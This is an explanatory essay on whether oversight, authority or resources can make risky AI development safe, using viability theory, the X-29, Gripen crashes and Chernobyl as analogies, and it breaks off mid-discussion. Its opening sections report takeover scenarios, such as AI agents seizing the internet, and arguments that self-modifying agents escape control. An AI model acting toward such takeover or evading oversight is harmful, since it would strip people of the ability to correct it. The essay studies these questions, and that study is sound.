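# Can control, authority or added resources make a risky AI trajectory safe?

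## The question, and what control, authority, resources and structure mean

In engineering, control means observing a system and acting on it to keep it within chosen limits. Thermostats do this for rooms, autopilots for aircraft, and human operators for chemical plants. Engineers and regulators have long held that control, combined with competent design and enough money, extends the range in which a dangerous machine can run safely. Some critics of how companies develop artificial intelligence (AI) think that human oversight, a power to stop, harder optimisation, or more money and time cannot by themselves make a dangerous course of development acceptable, because safety depends on how the whole system is built.

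Both views were easy to find in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies gave more time to safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks developers should probably slow down now so that they have the security and governance to brake later. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it with current methods and understanding. Amodei's and Christiano's remedies both involve time, which would address Scher's concern only if someone used it to change the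 methods. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown.

### The terms

The dispute is about a system's trajectory, which is the path it takes over time, including the states it can still reach from where it is. Suppose two companies offer the same AI model, one through its own servers and the other as a file that anyone may download. The products are identical today, but their trajectories differ because only the first company can still withdraw its model.

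Authority is the recognised right to decide, forbid or stop. Authority and control can exist separately. A board of directors may have the right to halt a system but be unable to do so in time, while a technician next to the power switch may be able to halt it without having the right. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Amodei all want humans to retain authority over society's future, but disagree about whether people could surrender it or become unable to exercise it.

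*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists four conditions a human reviewer needs for effective control: good enough evidence to judge by, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene, and a practical way to change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that reviewers who lack such conditions may remain formally "in the loop" but add little real control.

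Engineers also use "control authority" in a quite different sense, to mean the greatest force or rate of change that a controller can exert. A plainer name is the actuator limit. An actuator is the part that physically acts on the system, such as a motor, a valve or a rudder.

Resources are the money, staff, computing power, spare equipment and time that people add to make a system safer. System structure means the parts of a system, how they connect, what each can do, and how fast effects travel between them. Resources and structure overlap, because money can pay for a redesign. A second cooling pump is a resource, but running it from a separate power supply is a matter of structure. So someone who claims that more resources will not help may mean resources for expanding the same arrangement or resources for building a different one. Control and structure also overlap. The safety engineer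 Nancy Leveson, for example, treats all of safety as a control problem.

The critics also reject harder optimisation as a remedy. Harder optimisation means more optimisation pressure, which is how hard a process searches for whatever scores best on a given measure.

### Three claims that people run together

"Control will not save us" can mean that control is not sufficient for safety, that some states are beyond rescue by any available control, or that control makes no difference. These claims differ greatly in strength.

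Hardly anyone disputes that control is insufficient, even among those who most want more of it. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, concedes that a badly designed control layer can make a useful system brittle and that stronger control may bring new failure modes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is close to the standard view, accepts that humans cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends structured human decisions at defined points, based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

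Only some systems have states that are beyond rescue, so anyone who claims that a particular system has them must show it. Several writers make this claim, or a similar one, about advanced AI. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such AI cannot be fully controlled. The forum post *Designing for perpetual control* raises the concern that a machine that keeps learning, and so keeps modifying itself, will eventually take an unsafe path if only a tiny fraction of the possible paths of modification are safe. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues more narrowly that training and auditing a model's behaviour is highly effective for fixed models, but that a certificate for the present version of a self-modifying agent does not cover its later versions. This is a reason to control the process of modification as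 well as the output, not to give up on control.

The claim that control makes no difference is much stronger than the other two, and neither of them implies it. Brakes alone do not make driving safe, and at some speeds and distances no brakes can prevent a collision, but braking still reduces the speed of the impact.

### The viability kernel

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics associated with Jean-Pierre Aubin, makes the idea of a state beyond rescue exact. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, contrast it with optimal control, which selects the path that does best on some criterion and assumes a decision maker who knows the future and chooses once, at the start. Viability theory is concerned only with whether the system can keep satisfying its constraints.

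The central object is the viability kernel: the set of states from which at least one available course of control keeps the system within its safe limits for ever. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, defines it for equations with no explicit controller. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, give the version with one:

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{\, x \in K : \exists\, u(\cdot)\ \text{such that}\ \phi(t, x, u) \in K \ \text{for all}\ t \ge 0 \,\}$$

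Here $K$ is the set of safe states, $u(\cdot)$ is a course of control that respects the actuator limit, and $\phi(t,x,u)$ is the state the system reaches at time $t$ from $x$ under that control. The definition requires only that one good course of control exists. The controller may not find it, which is one reason control can fail even where rescue is possible.

From a state outside the kernel, no available control can keep the system within its limits. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) computes the kernel for a lake beside a farm, and from states outside it even the most severe control fails to keep the lake and farm within their limits. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same definition to AI agents. Their safe set contains the states from which the agent has some policy that avoids failure forever, where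 failure might mean a collision or a bank balance below the owner's living costs.

A small example contains most of what matters. Let a quantity $x$ change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u, \qquad -U \le u \le U$$

and let the safe limits be $-10$ and $10$. The quantity feeds on itself, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a hand: the larger it is, the faster it grows. The controller chooses $u$, and $U$ is the actuator limit.

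If $U = 1$ and $x$ starts at $0.5$, the controller can set $u = -0.5$, so that the two terms cancel and $x$ stays put. A harder push brings it back towards zero. Holding $x$ at any value takes a push of the same size, and the strongest push has size $1$, so the kernel is the interval from $-1$ to $1$. If $x$ starts at $1.5$, even the strongest push leaves $dx/dt = 0.5$, so $x$ rises, the shortfall grows, and no choice of $u$ prevents the exit. The control engineer Stein (2003) states the general rule that bounded control can stabilise an unstable system only locally.

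Even here, control delays the failure. With no control, $x$ goes from $1.5$ to the limit of $10$ in about 1.90 time units. With full control, it follows $1 + 0.5e^{t}$ and takes about 2.89. Somebody might change the system in the extra time, which is about one unit. Aubin also defines the $T$-viability kernel for this case, as the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits at least until time $T$.

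Resources can enlarge the kernel. If $U$ rises to 2, the kernel runs from $-2$ to $2$, and the start at $1.5$, which no allowed control could save before, can now be kept safe with $u = -1.5$. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) writes the set of possible controls as a subscript on the kernel, which makes explicit that whether a state can be rescued depends on the controls available.

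Delay can let the system leave the kernel. If $U = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, as before, but the controller does not act, the quantity grows as $0.5e^{t}$ and reaches 1, the edge of the kernel, after $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 time units. A controller who starts later than that has the same right to act and the same actuator as before, but cannot hold the system. In general, the deadline from a positive start $x_0$ inside the kernel is $\ln(U/x_0)$, as long as $U$ does not exceed 10, so each doubling of the actuator limit adds only 0.69 units. Halving the growth rate extends the deadline much more in this example. With $dx/dt = x/2 + u$ and $U$ still 1, the deadline from $0.5$ is about 2.77 units, four times as long. Reaching that deadline by strengthening the actuator alone would require raising $U$ to 8.

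Some faults need redesign. Add a second quantity, with the same safe limits, that the control does not reach:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y$$

If $y$ starts at exactly zero, it stays there. If it starts at $0.01$, it passes 10 after about 6.9 time units, whatever the controller does and however large $U$ is. This is the only place in the example where control makes no difference, and that is because $u$ has no effect at all on $y$. Someone who claims that control makes no difference to AI needs to show the same complete lack of effect. Evidence that control is weak or late does not show this.

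Fixing this requires the right change to the connection. Feeding the same $u$ into both equations would not work, because the difference $x - y$ would still grow by itself. A separate control acting on $y$ would work near zero. Changing the equation for $y$ to $dy/dt = -y$ would be better still, because any disturbance in $y$ would then die away without anyone monitoring it.

The example is far simpler than any real system. Nobody has written down equations for the development of AI, so whether that trajectory is inside its kernel, and how close it is to the edge, is a matter of judgement.

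### Safe and acceptable

The limits of $-10$ and $10$ were arbitrary, but somebody has to choose limits in real problems too. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calculates the kernel from an "acceptable set" of states and controls that a decision maker supplies. What a system can reach is a question of fact, even if a hard one, but whether a risk is acceptable also depends on how much risk people are willing to bear and who bears it.

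On TVW, Scher summarised a survey of AI researchers as a median view of "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if development continues. Even if that figure were exactly right, some people would call the risk intolerable and others would weigh it against the diseases that AI might cure. Calculating which states are reachable would not settle that disagreement, or whether the people who stand to gain most from fast development may impose the risk on everybody else.

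*Position* argues that a system with high expected benefit may still be unacceptable to deploy if nobody can reliably stop it. That ranks the ability to stop a system above its expected benefit, which is defensible but still a value judgement. LeCun instead regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger, because AI will mediate the information that people receive. Somebody who shares his worry could see a strong central power to halt AI as a new hazard.

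### Removing the hazard

Changing $y$ so that it dies away by itself is an example of inherent safety, which means removing a hazard by design so that no device or person has to act to prevent the harm. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, made the idea famous in the 1970s with the remark that what you don't have can't leak. He was criticizing the habit of storing large amounts of dangerous chemicals and then surrounding them with alarms.

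Process engineers rank safeguards in order of preference, starting with Kletz's idea of removing or shrinking the hazard, as when a plant replaces a flammable solvent with water. Passive barriers come next, such as a wall around a storage tank, which works without detecting anything or moving. Active devices rank lower, because a sensor that closes a valve needs power, maintenance and a correct reading. Procedures come last, because they rely on instructions, training and an operator who must notice the problem and respond correctly. Each step down the list adds something that has to work when needed. For an AI agent, the order might be never giving it a dangerous capability, then running it on a computer with no network connection, then automatic monitors, and last a human in the loop who approves its actions.

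The order is a preference, and engineers depart from it for good reasons. Removing one hazard can introduce another. Refrigerator makers replaced toxic gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were harmless in a kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Often the hazard is also what makes the thing useful, as with the energy in aviation fuel and possibly the abilities of an AI agent. Designers then combine several lesser safeguards and have to worry about common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In many industries they must also present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument relies on three barriers, the designers have to show that the barriers do not all depend on the same power supply.

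## The X-29: how far automatic control can make an unstable aircraft safe

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with wings that swept forward. Grumman built two to test composite materials and new aerodynamic ideas. No pilot could have flown one for long without a computer, because in some conditions a small tilt of the nose would have doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Yet the two aircraft made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992 without an accident.

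Automatic control can therefore make a machine safe, or at least safe enough for test pilots, even when no human could control it by hand. Engineers also have good equations for the X-29, so they can calculate roughly how far control could make it safe and what set that limit.

### Why anyone would build an unstable aircraft

The lift on an aircraft acts, in effect, at a single point, the centre of pressure. If that point lies behind the centre of gravity, the aircraft is stable. When a gust raises the nose, the wings produce more lift, which pushes the nose back down. If the centre of pressure lies ahead of the centre of gravity, the extra lift pushes the nose up further, which produces still more lift.

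Stability reduces an aircraft's performance. In a stable aircraft, the tail pushes down to keep the nose level, which works against the lift from the wings, and the tail also adds weight. Stein, whose employer Honeywell supplied the X-29's control hardware and software, explains that designers can reduce both effects by making the aircraft less stable. The X-29's designers wanted it to be only slightly unstable near and above the speed of sound. But the centre of pressure moves forward as an aircraft slows through the speed of sound, so an aircraft that is slightly unstable at supersonic speeds is highly unstable at subsonic ones.

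Control engineers measure this instability by the unstable pole, $p$, the rate at which a disturbance grows. Without correction, the disturbance increases as $e^{pt}$. The quantity $x$ in the earlier example had a pole of 1. The X-29's pole reached 6 radians per second (rad/s), which Stein compares to balancing a one-foot stick on the hand. People find sticks shorter than about a foot and a half very hard to balance, because human corrections are useful only up to about two cycles per second.

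A feedback loop does this balancing. Sensors measure how the nose is moving, a computer compares the motion with what the pilot has asked for, and hydraulic actuators move the control surfaces to remove the difference. On the X-29 these were the canards (small wings ahead of the main ones) and flaps on the wings and at the tail. The loop has to work for the whole flight, because if the controller of such an aircraft fails, in Stein's words, "you eject or you die". The X-29 carried backup channels for that reason.

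### Bode's integral

Feedback can easily correct a slow drift, but a fast shake may have reversed direction by the time the control surfaces have moved, so the correction makes it worse. Engineers describe this with the sensitivity function, $S$. For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency $\omega$, $|S(j\omega)|$ is the ratio of its effect with feedback to its effect without. A value of 0.1 means feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and a value of 2 means feedback doubles it.

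In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode published a theorem about this function for stable systems. The version for unstable systems is

$$\int_0^{\infty} \ln|S(j\omega)|\, d\omega \;=\; \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

On the left, $\omega$ runs over all frequencies in rad/s (about 6.3 rad/s make one cycle per second), and $j$ is the square root of $-1$. The natural logarithm, $\ln$, is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. On the right, the $p_i$ are the unstable poles, and their real parts, $\mathrm{Re}(p_i)$, are the growth rates. The X-29 had one unstable pole, at 6, so the right-hand side was $6\pi$, or about 18.8. The theorem applies to linear loops whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies.

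Stein interprets the integral as a conservation law. In a stable aircraft the right-hand side is zero, so reduction at some frequencies brings an equal amount of amplification at others. In an unstable aircraft the amplification must exceed the reduction. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. Other engineers call this tradeoff the waterbed effect.

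Suppose, as an illustration, that a controller halves all disturbances slower than 10 rad/s and spreads the resulting amplification evenly between 10 and 40 rad/s. With a stable aircraft, disturbances in that upper band grow by 26%. With an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, they grow by 136% for the same reduction in slow disturbances.

Stronger control can therefore make a stable system perform worse. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy describe an example in *What's New is What's Old*. Engineers tuning SORCE, a NASA satellite that studied the sun, first made the controller respond as fast as they could while keeping generous stability margins. But noise from the star trackers, the cameras that tell the satellite where it is pointing, fell in the frequency band where feedback amplified disturbances. Halving the controller's bandwidth made the pointing much better.

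Stein argues that the designer must fit all the amplification below the available bandwidth, his term for the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed. Even amplification that is spread thinly requires the loop to respond in a precise way at every frequency it covers, and physical hardware stops doing this at some point. Without this limit, the law might be harmless, since the designer could spread the amplification in an arbitrarily thin layer over an infinite frequency range.

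### Stein's estimate

This gives a way to estimate the best that any controller could do for the X-29. Stein assumed a simple shape for the sensitivity function. It rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, the performance bandwidth, below which the pilot wants good control. It then stays flat at a peak value $M_s$ up to the available bandwidth $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 beyond that. The flat stretch spreads the amplification evenly and so keeps the peak low. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA re-examination of the estimate, writes out the steps. Putting the shape into Bode's integral gives

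$$\Omega_1(\ln M_s - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M_s = \pi p$$

and solving for the peak gives

$$M_s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right)$$

For the X-29, $p = 6$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 40$ rad/s, so $M_s$ is about 1.73 (Stein's figure is about 1.75).

The peak measures how close the loop comes to instability. Feedback becomes unstable when corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the disturbance. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can take before this happens, and a peak of $M_s$ guarantees a phase margin of at least $2\arcsin(1/2M_s)$. For the X-29 this minimum is about 34 degrees, while the military specification required 45.

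In one of Grauer's models of the aircraft, a phase margin of 35 degrees is equivalent to about 43 milliseconds of extra delay, and a margin of 45 degrees to about 55 milliseconds. The margin allows for designers' errors, such as a wrong figure for the aircraft's mass or a sensor's lag.

Several design teams had tried to meet the specification with the most modern methods of the day, and all failed. Stein recalls heated arguments before everyone accepted that the limit was real, and he thinks a short calculation with Bode's integral at the start would have avoided them. The best phase margin he could get from a realistic version of his assumed shape was 35 degrees, and flight measurements matched that version closely. The X-29 flew only because it received special relief from the specification.

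The formula shows what would have helped. Only the first row below uses the X-29's actual values. The other rows apply the same formula to different values and are not results from Stein or Grauer.

| Case | Peak sensitivity | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| X-29 as built | 1.73 | 34° |
| Performance bandwidth cut to almost nothing | 1.60 | 36° |
| Unstable pole halved | 1.36 | 43° |
| Available bandwidth doubled | 1.31 | 45° |
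| Pole halved and bandwidth doubled | 1.17 | 51° |

Requiring less of the controller hardly helps, because most of the difficulty comes from the instability itself. Faster hardware or a less unstable airframe helps a lot, but a less unstable airframe would lose some of the efficiency the designers wanted.

More money can buy faster hardware, but it helps only if it is spent on the right parts. Stein lists the frequency at which each element of the control loop stops behaving predictably: roughly 120 rad/s for the sensors, 100 for the airflow, 70 for the actuators, and 40 for both the computer and the bending of the fuselage. If his list is right, a faster computer alone would have left the loop's limit at 40 because of the fuselage. A faster computer and a stiffer fuselage together would have raised it to 70, the limit of the actuators.

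Ruth and colleagues reach much the same view by comparing three simulated missile airframes, one stable and two unstable. For the most unstable one, with a pole of 12.9 rad/s, stabilisation used nearly all of the controller's capacity. They conclude that engineers who want better performance from such a vehicle should expect no further "magic" from control design. Engineers should instead consider faster actuators, higher sampling rates, or tighter limits on where the centre of gravity may lie, and settle these early in the programme.

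### What the NASA re-examination changed

Grauer checked the estimate against detailed models of the X-29 and its control system. He found that 40 rad/s was reasonable for the available bandwidth, but that Stein had the wrong reasons for it. The main limit was the actuators, whose response began to fall off at about 20 rad/s. The fuselage did not begin to bend until about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough.

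The aircraft's control law enabled it to reach 40 rad/s. In one of Grauer's models, which represents the backup control system at Mach 0.7, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s, but lag from sensors and filters reduced it to 16. The designers had added lead compensation, a filter that acts earlier because it responds to how fast a signal is changing as well as to its size. This raised the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s and the phase margin from 25 to 39 degrees.

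In practice, the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, although Stein had treated it as a fact about hardware that no controller could change. Good control design made the X-29 a good deal safer, but it did not change the value of Bode's integral, which Grauer found to be the same for all three versions of the loop. The compensation had only moved the amplification to frequencies where it did less harm.

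Grauer also found the method too imprecise to set design limits. Someone who applied it before the control law existed would probably have used the actuators' 20 rad/s as the available bandwidth. The formula then gives a peak of almost 3 and a guaranteed phase margin of only 19 degrees, which is far too pessimistic. But in Grauer's most demanding model of the main control system, the peak was 2.7, much worse than Stein's estimate, although the phase margin was 35 degrees, as Stein had said.

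The guaranteed phase margin is also only a minimum, and the actual margin can be larger. In another of Grauer's models, with a milder instability, the peak was 1.8 and the aircraft still had the full 45 degrees of phase margin. So a peak of 1.73 does not by itself prove that the specification was out of reach. The failure of several teams to meet it is better evidence.

Grauer was mainly interested in the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin developed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Its worst unstable pole, about 3.1 rad/s, is half that of the X-29, but its structure also begins to flex at about half the frequency, so it is not much easier to control. With plausible hardware figures, Stein's formula predicted more robustness than the detailed models showed. Grauer found that the margins read directly from the models were adequate by a lowered standard. The engineers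 had replaced the generic military requirements with ones that they thought more relevant to this aircraft and its mission.

Lowering the requirement was not necessarily reckless, because the military figures have to cover a fleet over its whole life, while a research aircraft flies rarely and under close watch. But part of the gap closed because people changed their minds about what was acceptable, and the X-29's 374 flights without an accident are too few to show that they were right for any wider use. Even if every flight carried a 1 in 125 risk of an accident, which is far too high for any airline, there would be about a 5% chance of completing all 374 without one.

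### Rate limits and the Gripen

All of this assumes a linear loop, in which a disturbance twice as large gets a correction twice as large. Real control surfaces have limits on how far and how fast they can move, so feedback makes an unstable aircraft only locally stable. A large enough disturbance or command puts it beyond recovery, as does leaving the viability kernel in the earlier example.

The limit on how fast a control surface can move, called the rate limit, is especially dangerous. Suppose a surface can turn at 60 degrees per second and its command oscillates at 6 rad/s. A swing of 5 degrees either way requires at most 30 degrees per second, so the surface can follow it. A swing of 15 degrees requires up to 90, so the surface falls behind and is still moving one way after the command has reversed. Larger commands then cause a longer lag, which reduces the phase margin. In Stein's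 simulation of the X-29, the aircraft responded in an orderly way to small commands, but above a certain size, a very slight further increase made it diverge.

A pilot can make this worse without any obvious mistake. He moves the stick, sees too little response, and moves it further. Then the delayed response arrives all at once, and he has to move the stick back the other way. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation, though the name unfairly blames the pilot, who is by then only one component in the control loop. He can stop the oscillation only by letting go of the stick.

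This happened twice to the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter made by Saab. On 2 February 1989 the first prototype swung violently from side to side as it came in to land, then tumbled along the ground. The pilot survived with a broken arm. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* reported that the chief investigator had seen no sign of pilot error. *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft by the Aeroseum museum, says investigators found that the pilot and the control system had come to oppose each other.

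Saab redesigned the control laws, the rules by which the computer turns stick movements and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. On 8 August 1993 the same pilot was flying a production Gripen in a display over a festival in central Stockholm when he lost control again. He ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on the island of Långholmen. About fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor, though one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

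*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official account of the second crash by SHK, Sweden's accident investigation board, attributes both crashes to faults in the control system. As the pilot levelled out of a slow turn, his stick movements drove the control surfaces to their maximum rate, and the delay between stick and response began to grow. He then pulled the stick back just as the stabilising system was also raising the nose, and the two commands added up. The aircraft was beyond control about 2.5 seconds after it began to leave the turn.

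The pilot was flying lower and at a steeper angle to the airflow than the display plan allowed, but later simulations showed that the same loss of control was possible at much smaller angles. SHK found that it happened because the system let the pilot command more than the control surfaces could deliver in time. Every Gripen had this flaw. When the pilot used his full authority, he took away the actuator capacity that the computer needed to keep the aircraft stable.

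Saab's engineers had known that the aircraft could go out of control in this way. They judged that no pilot would steer in a way that caused it, and SHK called that judgement reasonable. But the engineers also had data showing that oscillations became more likely when the control surfaces were moving at their maximum rate, and SHK thought this should have led to a deeper analysis. Much of the engineers' evidence came from simulators, where pilots moved the stick less than they did in the air. The control laws had also become so complex that their designers had to help check them, because hardly anyone else could.

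The aircraft had a warning that its control surfaces were moving at their maximum rate. All its warnings were delayed by about a second to reduce false alarms, but nobody had analysed how the delay would affect each one. The sequence lasted 2.5 seconds, and this warning came on too late for the pilot to act. That spring, evaluators at the Swedish defence procurement agency had found the warning a nuisance and recommended turning it down or removing it.

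The X-29 was about twice as unstable as the Gripen by Stein's estimate, and it was officially exempted from the usual margins, yet it was the Gripen that crashed twice. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45 degrees as a typical phase margin for an aircraft like the Gripen, which is the full military figure. But a phase margin describes the linear loop, and it shrinks drastically once the control surfaces reach their maximum rate. An estimate like Stein's uses only the pole and the bandwidths, so it would have wrongly ranked the X-29 as the riskier aircraft.

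Saab fixed the problem with better control software in its second redesign. The new version had 11 filters, which FlightGlobal reported limited the effect of the stick when the control surfaces approached their maximum rate. Rundqwist and colleagues, who worked at Saab, describe a related software limiter that holds commands below the rate at which the hydraulics saturate, with a feedback path that removes much of the lag the limiter would otherwise add. They claim a drastic improvement in stability margins. Resources probably helped too. FV-Nytt's *Positivt innehåll* (1994) records that a Swedish parliamentary commission expected the steps Saab's consortium and the procurement agency had taken to strengthen their expertise to make a good control system possible. The consortium had delivered 30 aircraft by the end of 1996.

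Faster control surfaces would have addressed the limit more directly, but SHK noted that they would have required extensive changes to the aircraft. The software solution leaves the pilot with a less agile aircraft than the one he could briefly command before. According to the board, any function that prevents him from exceeding the limit also reduces performance somewhat.

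## Chernobyl and EBR-II: operators' control and reactor design

On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho ran a small experimental reactor called EBR-II at full power with its automatic shutdown system disabled, and switched off its cooling pumps. The reactor shut itself down without damage. On 26 April, an operator at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button of a much larger reactor, and within about ten seconds it was breaking apart.

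Chernobyl's designers, like the X-29's, accepted an unstable machine partly for efficiency. But their shutdown system took 18 seconds to act fully, and in some conditions it at first made the instability worse. Stein names the accident and the first Gripen crash as catastrophes to which control systems traceably contributed.

### Reactivity and steam

A reactor makes heat by a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei and release more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. If each fission causes $k$ new fissions on average, the reactivity is

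$$\rho = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

At zero reactivity the power is steady. At positive reactivity it grows, and at negative reactivity it dies away.

Well under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds or more after the fission that produced them. This fraction is called $\beta$. While the reactivity $\rho$ is below $\beta$, the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for motors and people to respond. Above $\beta$, the reaction grows without them, and power can multiply many times within a second. Engineers therefore often measure reactivity in units of $\beta$.

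*A Nuclear Reactor* (Reisch, 2007) describes a reactor's basic equations as inherently unstable, but explains that common reactors also have stabilising feedback from the fuel and the moderator. The moderator is the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, add external control. In most Western reactors, water is both coolant and moderator, so if it boils, the reactor loses some of its moderator and the reaction weakens.

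The RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, used a graphite moderator to slow neutrons and water as coolant. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it turned to steam it absorbed fewer, while the graphite kept slowing them, so more steam could increase the power, which made more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this effect a positive void coefficient.

The strength of the void effect depended on how the operators had loaded the core. World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* notes that a new RBMK core has a negative void coefficient because it contains many fixed absorbers. Operators removed these as the fuel burned, which let them get more energy from it. The best account of the consequences is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, which includes two Soviet investigations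 as annexes. One, by a commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, gives measurements from the first RBMK, at Leningrad. With 211 absorbers in the core, the void effect was $-0.22\beta$. With 32, it was $+5.1\beta$, far more than enough for a runaway if the water boiled away. Chernobyl's Unit 4 had one absorber left in April 1986.

The designers had calculated that an RBMK that lost all its water would eventually shut itself down, but calculations between 1980 and 1987 showed the opposite.

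### The control rods

Most of the RBMK's control rods had a long piece of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorber. The rods are often described as graphite-tipped, which understates the graphite's length. When an operator raised the absorber out of the core, the displacer took its place and kept water out of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the displacer increased the difference in absorption between a raised rod and a lowered one, which made each rod more effective.

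But the displacer was shorter than the 7-metre-high core. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the lower column of water out of the core. That water had been absorbing neutrons, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the rod's own absorber arrived. INSAG calls this a positive scram (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

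When only a few rods were raised, this hardly mattered, because the others were already partly inserted and began to absorb neutrons at once. The important measure was the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. According to calculations that the Shteynberg commission cites, a shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods added strong negative reactivity. With 15, it added less than one $\beta$ of negative reactivity in the first six seconds. With 7, the effect was positive for the first eight seconds.

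### The night of 25 April

The crew were preparing to test a safety feature. If the station lost outside power, its turbines would go on spinning for a while, and the designers wanted to use that energy to keep the cooling pumps running. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage fell too quickly.

The operators began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By about 07:00 the margin had fallen below 15, where the rules required a shutdown, but they carried on. The computer's figure for the margin was unreliable that morning because it left out 12 of the rods. At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the station to postpone the test, so the reactor stayed at about half power until 23:10.

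At 00:28 on 26 April, as the operator switched from one automatic control system to another, the reactor's thermal power fell from about 500 megawatts (MW) to 30. The commission could not establish why. The drop made the reactor harder to control because it let xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, build up. At high power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms, but after power drops it accumulates for hours. To raise power despite the xenon, the operators had to pull out more control rods.

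By about 01:00 the operators had the reactor steady at 200 MW, roughly 6% of full power. The test plan called for 700 MW, but they went ahead with the test anyway. They started the last two of the eight main pumps, and the extra flow left very little steam in the core. Water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of new steam. At 01:22:30 the reactivity margin was 8 rods. Nobody in the control room knew this, because specialists calculated the figure from a magnetic tape after the accident.

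At 01:23:04 the crew shut off steam to the turbine and the test began. Four pumps slowed with the turbine, and total water flow fell by 10–15% over about 35 seconds. The recorded data show no rise in power during this time and nothing else that required anyone to intervene.

At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button. The commission could not find out why; he may have meant to end the test. The rods started down at 0.4 metres per second. At that speed, the graphite takes about three seconds to push out the lower column of water. Three seconds after he pressed the button, alarms showed that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 MW. Nine seconds after he pressed it, a signal showed that pressure was rising in the space around the core, which meant that fuel channels had burst. That space could withstand steam from only two burst channels. Steam from more than two could lift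 the 2,000-tonne cover and jam the rods, which by then were about half-way down.

The commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. But the institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and suggested an additional cause, such as trouble in the pumps. The institute had an obvious interest in that answer, though the calculations are sensitive to their assumptions. In the commission's preferred model, a 20% variation in the assumed distribution of power changed the calculated power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive, but that it did not much matter which weakness came first, since several could have destroyed the reactor.

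The commission also thought that from about 00:30 the emergency system could no longer have stopped the reactor without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. The reactor may still have been inside its viability kernel, because a slower way of controlling it might have worked, such as lowering a few rods at a time or first raising the short rods that entered from below. The chief designer had proposed in 1977 that an emergency signal should also insert those short rods, but the change was never made at Unit 4.

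### How the blame moved

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of violations by the operators. INSAG found this plausible and largely repeated it in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986). The Soviet experts had not told the meeting about the positive scram.

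Six years later the group withdrew several of the charges. INSAG-1 had stated that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 MW, but no such rule existed. The procedures required the operators, at low power, to disable the signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had criticised them for doing so and claimed that the signal would have saved the plant, but the group now thought that an automatic shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor about half a minute earlier. The operators had also disconnected the emergency cooling system, but the chief engineer had given permission and it did not affect the accident.

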